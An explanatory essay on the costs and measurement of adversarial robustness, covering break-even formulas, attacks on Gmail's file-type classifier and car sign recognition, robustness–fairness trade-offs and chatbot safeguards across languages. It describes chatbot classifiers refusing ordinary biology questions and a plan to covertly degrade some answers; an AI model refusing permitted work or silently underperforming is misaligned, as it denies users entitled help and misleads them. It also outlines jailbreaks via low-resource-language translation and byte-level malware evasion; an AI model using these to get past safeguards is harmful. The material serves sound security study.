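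Anthropic has since removed many of the false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced switches on biology questions by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results should now rarely cause a switch, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do. When Fable 5.1 followed in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, so false refusals can also cost the provider money.

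Users can weigh such a drawback only if they know about it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to lower the quality of some answers about building advanced language models without telling the user. After strong criticism, it made these interventions visible and warned in a statement to Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### The break-even point

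Raff and colleagues offer a simple way to decide whether robustness is worth its cost. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by switching to a robust model, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$, and an error caused by an attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The two models then cost the same when

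$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p=c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The left side is the average cost of errors per input for the ordinary model, and the right side is the same for the robust model. If both kinds of error cost the same, the equation reduces to

$$z=pA$$

When an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, a loss of no more than 0.95 points.

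This rule is too generous to robust models. The last term of the equation gives the robust model the same error rate under attack as on ordinary inputs, but MeanSparse gets 93.6% of clean images right and only 75.28% under AutoAttack. If *R* is the measured robust accuracy, the robust model's cost from attacks becomes $c_a\,p\,(1-R)$, and the tolerable loss is

$$z=\frac{c_a}{c_n}\cdot\frac{pR}{1-p}$$

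If 100 of 10,000 images are attacks, the best ordinary model mislabels about 50 of the 9,900 clean images and all 100 attacked ones. MeanSparse mislabels about 634 clean images and 25 attacked ones. It prevents 75 errors on attacked images but adds 584 on clean ones, so it is worth using only if an error on an attacked image does at least 7.8 times as much harm as one on a clean image. If both errors were equally harmful, attacks would have to make up more than 7% of all images for MeanSparse to be worth using.

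The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of attacks. The last column uses RobustBench's weaker ordinary model, which has 94.78% clean accuracy.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Required cost of an attack error, against the best ordinary model | Required cost, against RobustBench's ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.7 times an ordinary error | 0.14 times |
| 1 in 100 | 7.8 times | 1.6 times |
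| 1 in 1,000 | 78 times | 16 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 780 times | 160 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 78,000 times | 16,000 times |

The choice of ordinary model changes the answer fivefold. A somewhat lower robust accuracy changes it much less. Using MeanSparse's 73.10% accuracy under an adaptive attack raises the figure from 7.8 to 8.0.

Both formulas assume an attacker who always beats the ordinary model. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. A weaker attacker raises the robust model's score but gives a buyer less reason to choose it, because the ordinary model also does better. Against such attackers, the formula should use the difference between the two models' accuracies under the same attack in place of *R*. If an attack works a third of the time on the ordinary model and a tenth of the time on the robust one,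 and 1% of images are attacked, an attack error would have to be about 25 times as harmful as an ordinary one to justify choosing the robust model, instead of 7.8 times.

Training costs raise the threshold further. Raff and colleagues say that adversarial training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. A firm can divide the extra expense by the number of decisions the model will make before its next retraining, and add the result to the robust model's cost per decision. The added cost matters little for a model that makes a billion decisions, but it could determine whether robust training is worthwhile for one that makes ten thousand.

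The same reasoning works for chatbots, where the ordinary error is a false refusal. The 2025 classifiers blocked an extra 81% of jailbreak attempts and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations. If one conversation in a million were a jailbreak attempt, the classifiers would be worth having if a successful attempt did at least 4,700 times as much harm, on average, as a false refusal. A jailbreak that produces a rude poem clearly does less harm than that, but one that gives detailed help with a chemical weapon would do far more.

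### What if attacks are rare but very costly?

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models at present. Their advice makes sense where a fooled model does little damage. If someone tricks an online shop's image classifier into listing a lamp as a chair, the error does about as much harm as any other, and hardly any shop would face enough attacks to justify the thousands of extra mistakes a robust model would make.

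Choosing the ordinary model is much less safe where one attack can be very expensive. Suppose a wrongly approved payment costs a firm $5 million, 100,000 times the $50 in staff time that a wrongly blocked one costs. If the firm's models were as accurate as MeanSparse and the best ordinary model, one attack in about 1.3 million payments would be enough to justify the robust one. Raff and colleagues note that a fraudster can move stolen money out of legal reach, so an error caused by an attack may cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary error. They make exceptions for banks, governments and companies whose models other firms build into their products.

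Nobody can measure such a small share of attacks in advance. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand to set an upper limit on *p*. If a firm checks 3,000 predictions and finds no attack, it can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of inputs. Showing that they make up less than one in a million would take about 3 million checks. An audit can therefore be enough for the shop but not for the payments firm, which has to base its decision on what an attacker could gain.

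The share of attacks may also change. Attackers look for the easiest way in, and Raff and colleagues expect that as companies improve their other security, attacking the models will eventually become the easiest way. They advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

Even when the possible loss is large, another measure may protect better than a robust model. Raff and colleagues describe how criminals took $77 million from a Chinese government tax office. They used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool the facial recognition that the office relied on to validate invoices. A model that withstands changes of 8/255 to each pixel might not have helped, since a deepfake is a new image rather than a slightly altered one. Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints or, better, registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key. If such a measure stops nine attacks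 in ten, each remaining attack would have to cause ten times the loss to justify adding a robust model.

Sometimes no such measure is available, as with antivirus programs, which anyone can buy, take apart and test malicious files against at home. Researchers found that text from the whitelist of one such program, Cylance, could make malicious files pass as harmless. According to Raff and colleagues, robust methods were one of the few workable remedies.

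Break-even calculations also treat one loss of $5 million as equal to 100,000 losses of $50. A small firm might survive the small losses but not the single large one, so it could reasonably pay more for protection than the break-even amount. And $c_a$ should include harm to people outside the firm. Most of the damage from a biological weapon would fall on people who had never used the chatbot, so a developer that counted only its own losses would choose too little protection.

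Anthropic said it accepted so many false positives in biology because of the possibility of catastrophic misuse. The calculation supports a strict safeguard even if such misuse is extremely unlikely, but it doesn't justify applying that safeguard to every biology question for longer than necessary. Blocking a question about a blood test burdens the user as much as blocking one about a virus, but it prevents far less harm.

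## Do the scores match real attacks and what users need to know?

Whether a defence is worth using depends partly on how well its test scores predict its performance outside the laboratory. The few studies of real attackers and finished products suggest that the scores are poor predictors and can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Researchers also know little about what the people who rely on these scores want to learn from them.

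### Do real attackers use gradients?

PGD and three of the four attacks in AutoAttack follow a model's gradient. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that real attackers hardly ever do this and instead get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics. Four of the six authors worked at technology or security companies, including Meta and Norton. The material published with the paper includes 100 "evasive" phishing pages (fake websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords) and the entries to a 2021 anti-phishing contest. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team couldn't identify any attacker who had computed gradients for a real attack.

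The usual explanation is that attackers have easier ways to get the same result. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, note that someone who wants to fool an image classifier can try pictures until one works, or adjust the brightness or contrast.

Gradient attacks are also hard to carry out against some systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) discusses detectors that look for signs of hacking in network traffic. Outsiders can't see the gradients of such a detector, which isn't designed to answer their queries. The measurements it uses also depend on each other, so an attacker can't change each one freely the way they could change the pixels of an image. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model.

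A gradient-based score can still be informative about simple attackers. If a thorough search finds no harmful change within a budget, a careless search within the same budget probably won't either. The bigger problem is that real attackers don't keep to the budget. A phisher who redraws a bank's logo may change many pixels by far more than 8/255, which a score measured at 8/255 doesn't cover.

The lack of known gradient attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. Victims may not notice an attack or may keep quiet about it, and an altered file doesn't show how its maker chose the changes. Gradient attacks may also have become easier since 2022, because AI agents can now write working attacks on some published defences from their code.

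### How much access do attackers have?

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work directly with AI models what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% described a system open to a white-box attack by an outsider, while 34.6% described one open to a black-box attack by an outsider.

Survey respondents also said how many queries an outsider could make. The next table compares their answers with the number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks need.

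| Queries | Share of respondents who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most systems in the survey allowed either very few queries or unlimited queries, while most of the attacks were designed for the range in between. Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, makes up to 5,000 queries per image. At most 24% of respondents had a system that would allow this.

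These figures probably understate the risk. They cover only outsiders, but employees or clients may have much more access. A model can also be less secret than its owner thinks. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) took a model from someone else and trained it further on their own data. If the original is public, an attacker can prepare a white-box attack on it that may also work on the adapted version.

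The percentages are rough because Grosse and colleagues recruited people through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and a quarter of them skipped at least one of the main access questions.

### An attack on Gmail's malware scanner

Gmail checks attachments for malware in stages. A fast scan looks for known malware, and other programs then identify the file's type and send it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. Magika, a neural network that Google had released publicly, is one of the programs that identify file types. Gmail used the same parameters as the public version, so anyone could prepare a white-box attack.

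Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, tested whether small changes to a file could make Magika send it to the wrong scanner. They used seven common file formats and changed only bytes that the files could work without. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify the file in 90% of cases. With more changes, the attack always succeeded.

The 90% is the failure rate of one component, and Gmail had other checks. To test the whole pipeline, the team chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs had missed, and disguised it further to get past the checks that didn't depend on Magika. Gmail delivered it to a second account that the team controlled. The whole system could therefore fail, but one test file isn't enough to estimate how often.

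Using gradients usually takes more effort than it is worth, but this attack is an exception. Malware that can fool a specialised scanner takes a lot of work to write, and it was easier to change a few bytes and avoid that scanner altogether.

The team then looked for a defence. Training a new copy of Magika and keeping it secret wasn't enough, because attacks prepared on the team's own substitute model still fooled the secret copy 35% of the time by changing 10 bytes. Attacks prepared on several substitutes worked better. The team developed a stronger defence, which Gmail now uses. Against it, an attacker with plenty of resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

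This is an improvement, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of how hard an attack is. A limit on changes makes sense for a photograph, because a person might notice large ones. Nobody looks at the spare bytes of a PDF, and the team found that most common formats have room for more than 1,000 of them in the part of the file they examined, so an attacker has no reason to stop at 50. As Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, the count is more useful for comparing defences than for describing a real attacker's limits. An estimate of the time or money needed for a successful attack would be more useful to Gmail's operators.

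### Traffic signs and real cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The altered signs consistently fooled the car in real driving conditions. Earlier and later studies also described attacks with high success rates, but most tested them only on research models.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three of these attacks, which use stickers to stop a car from recognising a sign, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on two public AI models. They then drove each car across the roof of a car park at 5 miles per hour towards a stop sign or a speed-limit sign.

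Only one of the cars recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model. The team tested each combination three times. The table compares the results with the success rates that the original papers reported for their attacks on unfamiliar research models.

| Attack | Success on research models | Success on cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 30 runs |
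| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 30 runs |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 30 runs |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.7% |

The research scores got the ranking of the attacks wrong as well as the average. FTE, the strongest attack on research models, never worked on a car. RP2 was the weakest on those models, but one version of it fooled one car's stop-sign recognition every time. Both successful combinations involved that car and that sign. The 6.7% average therefore greatly understates the risk for that car's owner and overstates it for owners of the other three.

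Weak copies of the attacks probably don't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three because the original code wasn't public, but their versions did about as well as the originals or better in tests that followed the original papers. The small number of runs is a more serious limitation, because an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail three runs in a row about one time in 16. The team also tested only at low speed and in sunshine.

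One possible explanation for the low success rate is that some cars remember signs. In three of the four models, the system kept a sign in memory until the car had passed it, even if the team had removed the sign a minute earlier. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, it only has to work once. If an attack has a probability *p* of working at each of *n* independent moments, then

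$$P(\text{hide a real sign})=p^n \qquad P(\text{show a false sign})=1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.5 and five moments, the first probability is about 3% and the second about 97%. A score that averages over video frames would be 50% in both cases. When Wang and colleagues applied a more realistic version of this calculation to earlier research, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from 50–90% to at most 6.6%, even though the attacker had white-box access.

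But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The cars' recognition models must also differ in how easy they are to fool, and the scores from research models didn't indicate which car would be vulnerable.

### Do the scores predict performance under natural change?

In the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Umeå University), Meyers (2025) concludes that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform against real attacks. This conclusion is based on a survey of five years of attacks and defences in computer vision and measurements of their running times, rather than on field evidence like the tests on cars.

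The thesis proposes a measure closer to the effort an attacker needs. It compares the time needed to train a model with the time the model can withstand an attack. If breaking a model takes much less time than training it, the attacker has the advantage, and a developer can reject the design early. In one of the studies, Meyers and colleagues found that attackers could spend a few cents to break models that cost several dollars to train.

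Meyers also treats the failure rate under attack as an upper limit on the failure rate in the real world, reasoning that chance is unlikely to do more damage than a deliberate attacker. But this holds only if natural changes stay within the limits of the test, and they often don't. If a photograph becomes brighter by a tenth of the full range, each colour value changes by about 25, three times the usual budget of 8. Fog or a dirty lens can change it much more.

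In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including artificial changes to images and new sets of photographs. Models that were more robust to the artificial changes were often little or no more robust to the natural ones. Similarly, in the loan experiment at the start, adversarial training helped much less against random corruption than against the attack used in training. Anyone worried about bad weather or a new group of customers should therefore test for those changes separately.

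### Do robust classifiers see what people see?

People may also expect a robust classifier to classify images more as they do, because unnoticeable changes are less likely to fool it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers disagreed. For example, one classifier's label might be "lion" and the other's "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

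On pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each of the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than a coin flip. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's own choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures weren't simply too confusing to label. Even when all ten people chose the same label, the classifiers did no better than chance.

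The experiment's design explains part of this result. Because the two classifiers always preferred opposite labels, every human choice agreed with exactly one of them. The average across the four classifiers therefore had to be 50%, whatever the people saw. The individual scores are more informative, because one classifier could have scored much higher if others scored lower. In the team's simulations, a classifier that judged the pictures as people did would have agreed with them about 86% to 88% of the time, and none of the four came close to this.

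For a fairer comparison, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 classifiers from RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures. On average, these classifiers agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers were not noticeably closer to human judgement.

These pictures are still unusual, because the team searched for cases where robust classifiers disagree. The 67.3% therefore doesn't estimate how often such classifiers would agree with people about ordinary photographs. The result does mean that a buyer can't infer from a high robustness score that a classifier's mistakes will be ones a person would understand or expect. It doesn't contradict the scores themselves, which only cover tiny changes to real photographs.

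### What do people want from an assessment?

Even a score that predicted attacks perfectly might not help someone choose a system. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) explain why in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, using the economic concept of *utility*, the benefit that a particular person gets from a product. A model gains on a leaderboard only when its rank rises, but users benefit from every improvement in accuracy and are worse off if the model is large, slow or uses a lot of energy. A model can therefore rank first and be too expensive for anyone to use.

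This also affects which models developers build. In one of the paper's examples, a simple model has 81% accuracy and the top-ranked model has 92%. A small, cheap model with 85% accuracy might suit many users best, but few developers would build one because it wouldn't rank first.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky complained that leaderboards for language models ignored robustness. A leaderboard that ranks models by robustness corrects this but can still omit other qualities users care about, because a model may rise in the ranking by becoming slower or less accurate on ordinary inputs. They recommend that leaderboards report the drawbacks that matter to users and let each user decide how much weight to give them. One could estimate those weights by asking people what they would pay for a specific improvement, such as how much extra they would pay each month for an email agent if it halved the number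 of successful prompt injections.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky offer this as an opinion, without a survey, and the users they have in mind are specialists who build language software. Surveys of practitioners give some idea of what such people want. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. A better score wouldn't help them much unless it came with advice on how to act on it.

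Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners in the summer of 2026 to rate 43 requirements for a robustness audit. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". The table gives the three highest results, the two lowest, and two in between that concern scores and their readers.

| An audit should … | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| work with the system's existing infrastructure | 88% |
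| check the quality of the data | 88% |
| document risks, evidence and conclusions | 87% |
| use standard robustness metrics | 83% |
| provide tools and documents that their readers can understand | 81% |
| include training methods that improve robustness | 73% |
| involve people according to the risk they face | 72% |

Respondents could easily agree with all of these because the survey didn't make them choose, so we can't tell from it whether practitioners would give up a standard metric to get a clearer report. With 128 respondents, differences of a few percentage points also mean little. Of those respondents, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. Only about 8% of the people invited took part.

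The written comments are more useful, because people had to say what they would change. Several wanted auditors to state what they had not covered and how much access they had. Others wanted lighter checks for low-risk systems, and one pointed out that a result holds only for a particular context and time. Two respondents noticed that the list left out components from other companies, such as a language model that a firm reaches over the internet, so Owotogbe's team added a 44th requirement to cover them. These requests concern whether a result still applies to the system somebody is actually using, rather than how precise the percentage is.

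Hardly any research asks everyday users what they want from a robustness assessment. The people in these surveys build, secure or evaluate AI systems. Someone who lets an agent read their email might care most about how often it will leak something, whether they would find out, and who would pay for the damage, but this is a guess. Researchers could test it by showing people different reports on the same two systems and checking which report helps them choose the system that suits their needs. Relying on practitioners' answers instead would be risky, because the requirement they supported least was the one about deciding which people to involve.

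### Two measures that are closer to ordinary use

Including the conditions that an operator expects can make a score more relevant. *Expected viable performance*, the average that McCoppin and colleagues proposed, does this by weighting performance at each size of change by the likelihood of that change, and counting performance below the operator's minimum as zero.

The two classifiers from the earlier example show how much the likelihoods matter. Model A gets 90% of unaltered images right and 80% of images under attack with a budget of 3 to 8 steps. Model B gets 100% and 60%. With a minimum of 70% and equal weight on every size of change, A scored much better than B. But suppose the operator expects 99% of images to be unaltered and 1% to be attacked within that range. Model A's expected viable performance is then 0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 80%, or 89.9%. Model B gets no credit under attack because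 60% is below the minimum, but it still scores 99%. Model A is the better choice only if more than one image in nine is attacked.

The result is a single number that reflects a particular operator's situation, unlike a leaderboard rank. Its accuracy depends on the operator's estimate of how often attacks happen and how large they are. The measure treats all errors as equally harmful, so it doesn't replace the break-even calculation when one successful attack could be very expensive.

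Face recognition has a simpler solution, which is to report two error rates together. Someone may try to unlock another person's phone by holding up a photograph or wearing a mask, so many systems check whether the face in front of the camera is real. The international standard for testing these checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines an error rate for each side:

- The *attack presentation classification error rate* is the share of spoofing attempts that the check accepts as genuine.
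- The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects as spoofs.

Testers calculate the first rate separately for each kind of spoof, so good results against printed photographs can't hide poor results against masks.

Suppose one setting of a phone's check accepts 2% of masks and rejects 1% of genuine attempts, while a stricter setting accepts 0.5% of masks and rejects 6% of genuine attempts (the numbers are invented). Someone who unlocks their phone 50 times a day would be wrongly rejected about once every two days with the first setting and three times a day with the second. An ordinary user can understand this choice without knowing what a perturbation budget is. A journalist with confidential sources might accept the extra rejections, while most people probably wouldn't. If the manufacturer published only the rate for masks, the stricter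 setting would look four times better, and nobody could see that it rejects genuine attempts six times as often.

A mask that passes this check must still resemble the owner closely enough for the phone to recognise the face, so the rate at which masks pass isn't the chance that a thief gets in. That rate is also harder to confirm than the rate of rejected owners once the phone is on sale. Owners notice when their phone rejects them, so the manufacturer can compare the laboratory figure with everyday experience. A successful spoof may leave no trace, and the laboratory rate for masks is only as realistic as the masks the testers made.

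## Does an average score hide unequal protection between groups?

Suppose a system has a robust accuracy of 80% for nine tenths of the people it serves and 40% for the rest. The average is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%, or 76%, which is close to the larger group's score. But out of every 1,000 people, the system fails 240 under attack, and 60 of those are among the 100 people in the smaller group. A system with 75% for everyone would rank lower on a leaderboard, although it would protect the smaller group far better.

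### Some groups are easier to attack

A classifier can be equally accurate for two groups on ordinary inputs and still protect them unequally. The classifier divides possible inputs into regions with different labels, and a small change can make it mislabel an input close to the border, or *decision boundary*. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) say that a classifier has *robustness bias* if the members of some group lie significantly closer to or further from the boundary than everyone else.

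In one toy example, a classifier labels every unaltered point correctly, but an attacker with a fixed budget can flip 70% of the points in one group and 30% in the other. With a different boundary that is also 100% accurate on the same points, the same attacker can flip 30% of each group. Fairness measures based only on a model's ordinary outputs give these two classifiers the same scores.

For a group *P* and a budget τ, the basic quantity is

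$$I_P(\tau)=\frac{\text{members of }P\text{ labelled correctly and further than }\tau\text{ from the boundary}}{\text{all members of }P}$$

This is the group's robust accuracy at that budget. As with models A and B earlier, the area under the curve across all budgets is the group's mean adversarial distance. Nanda and colleagues compare this area with everyone else's, so a result of −0.2 means the group's mean distance is 20% shorter.

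Nobody can compute the exact distance for a large neural network, so the team estimated it using attacks for an upper bound and randomised smoothing for a lower bound. They tested both methods on a simple model whose exact distances are easy to calculate, checking whether each method correctly identified groups as more or less robust than the rest. Both attacks were right for 125 of 151 groups (83%), and smoothing for 101 (67%). Guessing would get about half right, so smoothing is weak evidence about any single group. It also measures the smoothed system, which isn't quite the model people use.

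Most of the 151 groups were image categories, but some were groups of people. The team trained several networks to estimate age from UTKFace, a set of face photographs. Faces labelled "Black" tended to be easier to attack in all the networks, and faces labelled "Asian" were harder. Nanda and colleagues accept that such labels are crude and that guessing age from a face is a dubious task. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as age. Photographs of children were among the hardest to attack, so a group with more children would look more robust for that reason alone. Comparing people of the same age would help to separate the effect of age from that of the racial label.

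Ordinary image faults can also affect groups unequally. Dooley (2022), in *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, tested commercial face detectors on images with simulated noise and other natural corruptions. The detectors made more errors on people who were older, darker-skinned or masculine-presenting. The corruptions were not attacks, so the result concerns natural rather than adversarial robustness.

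### Adversarial training favours the easy classes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that adversarial training helps some image classes much more than others. They trained the same network with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of images in each class, and attacked both versions with PGD at 8/255.

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
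|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| All ten classes | about 93% | 84.5% | 43.6% |

The ordinary model had 0% robust accuracy on every class, so all classes were equally unprotected. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy for every class, but cats gained the least and also lost the most clean accuracy.

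Xu and colleagues explain this with two classes of unequal difficulty. In a simplified version with one measurement and illustrative numbers, the easy class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, while the hard class has a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier assigns everything above a cut-off to the hard class. Without an attacker, the cut-off with the fewest errors is −0.34. If an attacker can move every measurement by 1 towards the other class, the best cut-off rises to 0.24, further into the hard class's range.

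| Error rate | Cut-off at −0.34 (ordinary) | Cut-off at 0.24 (robust) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy class, no attack | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Hard class, no attack | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Easy class, under attack | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Hard class, under attack | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Both classes, under attack | 25.3% | 23.0% |

The attack pushes the classes together, and the easy class is denser where they overlap. Moving the cut-off therefore corrects more errors on easy items than it adds on hard ones. The average error under attack falls by 2.3 points, so a developer who checked only the average would call this an improvement, even though the hard class's error rises by 10 points.

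To narrow such gaps, a developer can check each class during training and give extra attention to those that fall too far behind. Xu and colleagues tried giving errors on a weak class more weight and training that class against larger changes. Using both methods raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 17.3% to 30.5%. Average robust accuracy also rose, from 43.6% to 47.3%, while average clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.0%. The gains outweigh the loss, but the worst class was still 17 points below the average. On photographs of house numbers, the same combination improved average clean accuracy as well. Three years later, *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the fairness of adversarially trained models as unsatisfactory.

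### Cats and cars are not groups of people

Class gaps matter to anyone who depends on a particular class. A car that recognises most traffic signs under attack but not stop signs is dangerous even if its average score is high. But a gap in robustness between cats and cars doesn't establish one between women and men, or between ethnic groups, because a class is the answer the model has to give, and people from every group can appear in every class. Xu and colleagues mention that face identification might protect some ethnic communities less, but their experiments used only image classes.

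Nanda's team compared groups of people, but on networks with ordinary training, so neither paper shows that adversarial training widens gaps between protected groups. It could widen them if one group's inputs were harder to classify, or if a group appeared more often in the hard classes. Developers would have to test their own system for this.

There is also evidence that robust training can make a model fairer. In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) trained text classifiers with methods that certify that a label won't change when words are swapped for similar ones. They reasoned that a model that learns to treat "problems" and "qualms" alike might also be less sensitive to the difference between "waiter" and "waitress".

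One task was to detect toxic comments, where classifiers often wrongly flag harmless comments that mention gay people or other minorities. The team added up how far each group's rates of correct and false flags were from the overall rates. For a simple neural network, certified training cut this total from 0.508 to 0.184. The network's score for telling toxic comments from harmless ones fell from 0.957 to 0.913, where 1 is perfect. For a larger language model, BERT, the total fell from 0.553 to 0.286 with no loss on the task.

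On a second task, guessing people's occupations from their biographies, the simple network's gender gap fell only slightly, from 0.131 to 0.127. It fell to 0.104 when the team added pairs such as "he" and "she" to the permitted swaps. On the toxicity task, adding the pairs made the results less fair than they were with certified training alone, perhaps because the pairs didn't cover sexual orientation or non-binary people.

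A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier protects every group well, since one that never flags anything treats all groups alike. These gaps also come from unaltered texts, so they don't show whether the classifiers protected each group equally well under attack.

Making a model fairer can make it easier to attack. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021) compared four types of model on eight datasets, including mortgage and credit records. No type was best on every measure. On the mortgage data, a logistic regression approved Black applicants at only a quarter of the rate for white applicants, while a gradient-boosting model (which combines many small decision trees) approved them at 95% of the rate for white applicants. Reweighting the training data to reduce bias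 often lowered adversarial robustness, sometimes by a lot, but raised it in a few cases. The team attacked only 20 records per run, so small differences in robustness mean little. They also didn't compare robustness between groups.

### Attacks that leave accuracy unchanged

The attacks discussed so far aim to cause wrong answers, and unfairness is a side effect. An attacker can also deliberately try to make a model unfair. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 380 papers, treats whether a model stays fair when someone manipulates its inputs as a separate problem.

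Suppose a bank scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in each group would repay. The numbers are invented.

| | Group 1 before | Group 2 before | Group 1 after | Group 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Bad borrowers approved | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Total approved | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

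The attack causes ten more people in group 1 to be approved for loans and ten more in group 2 to be rejected. In each group it corrects five wrong decisions and makes five correct ones wrong, so accuracy stays at 80% overall and in each group. The ratio of the two approval rates, known as *disparate impact*, falls from 1 to 0.67. Robust accuracy would not reveal this attack. The bank would have to check how often good borrowers in each group get loans, which has gone from 80% in both groups to 90% in group 1 and 70% in group 2.

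*To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) tests models against attacks on disparate impact separately from attacks on accuracy. Its datasets include census incomes and German credit records, and it reports the share of correct decisions for Black and white people in each outcome. An attacker can also make a model unfair by adding false records to the training data, though it is less clear who would do this. A loan applicant gains nothing from a general shift in approvals, but a malicious insider or someone who wants to discredit the bank might have a reason to try.

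### Do chatbot safeguards hold in every language?

The obvious way to group chatbot users is by language. Studies usually find that safeguards are weaker in *low-resource* languages, which have little training text. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites a study in which translating harmful requests into such languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer results are less uniform.

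*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five companies on 315 requests in ten languages. The study ran each model at several levels of randomness, which made 61 combinations of model and randomness level, and collected ten responses to every request. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 combinations were least safe in English, including all those of the Grok and DeepSeek models. Grok models gave unsafe responses 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the requests explained very little of this, and a second set of requests produced a similar pattern. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) also found that English was the safest language for open models but one of the least safe for Claude Sonnet.

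To find out where the differences come from, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from school testing, which separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of each question:

$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

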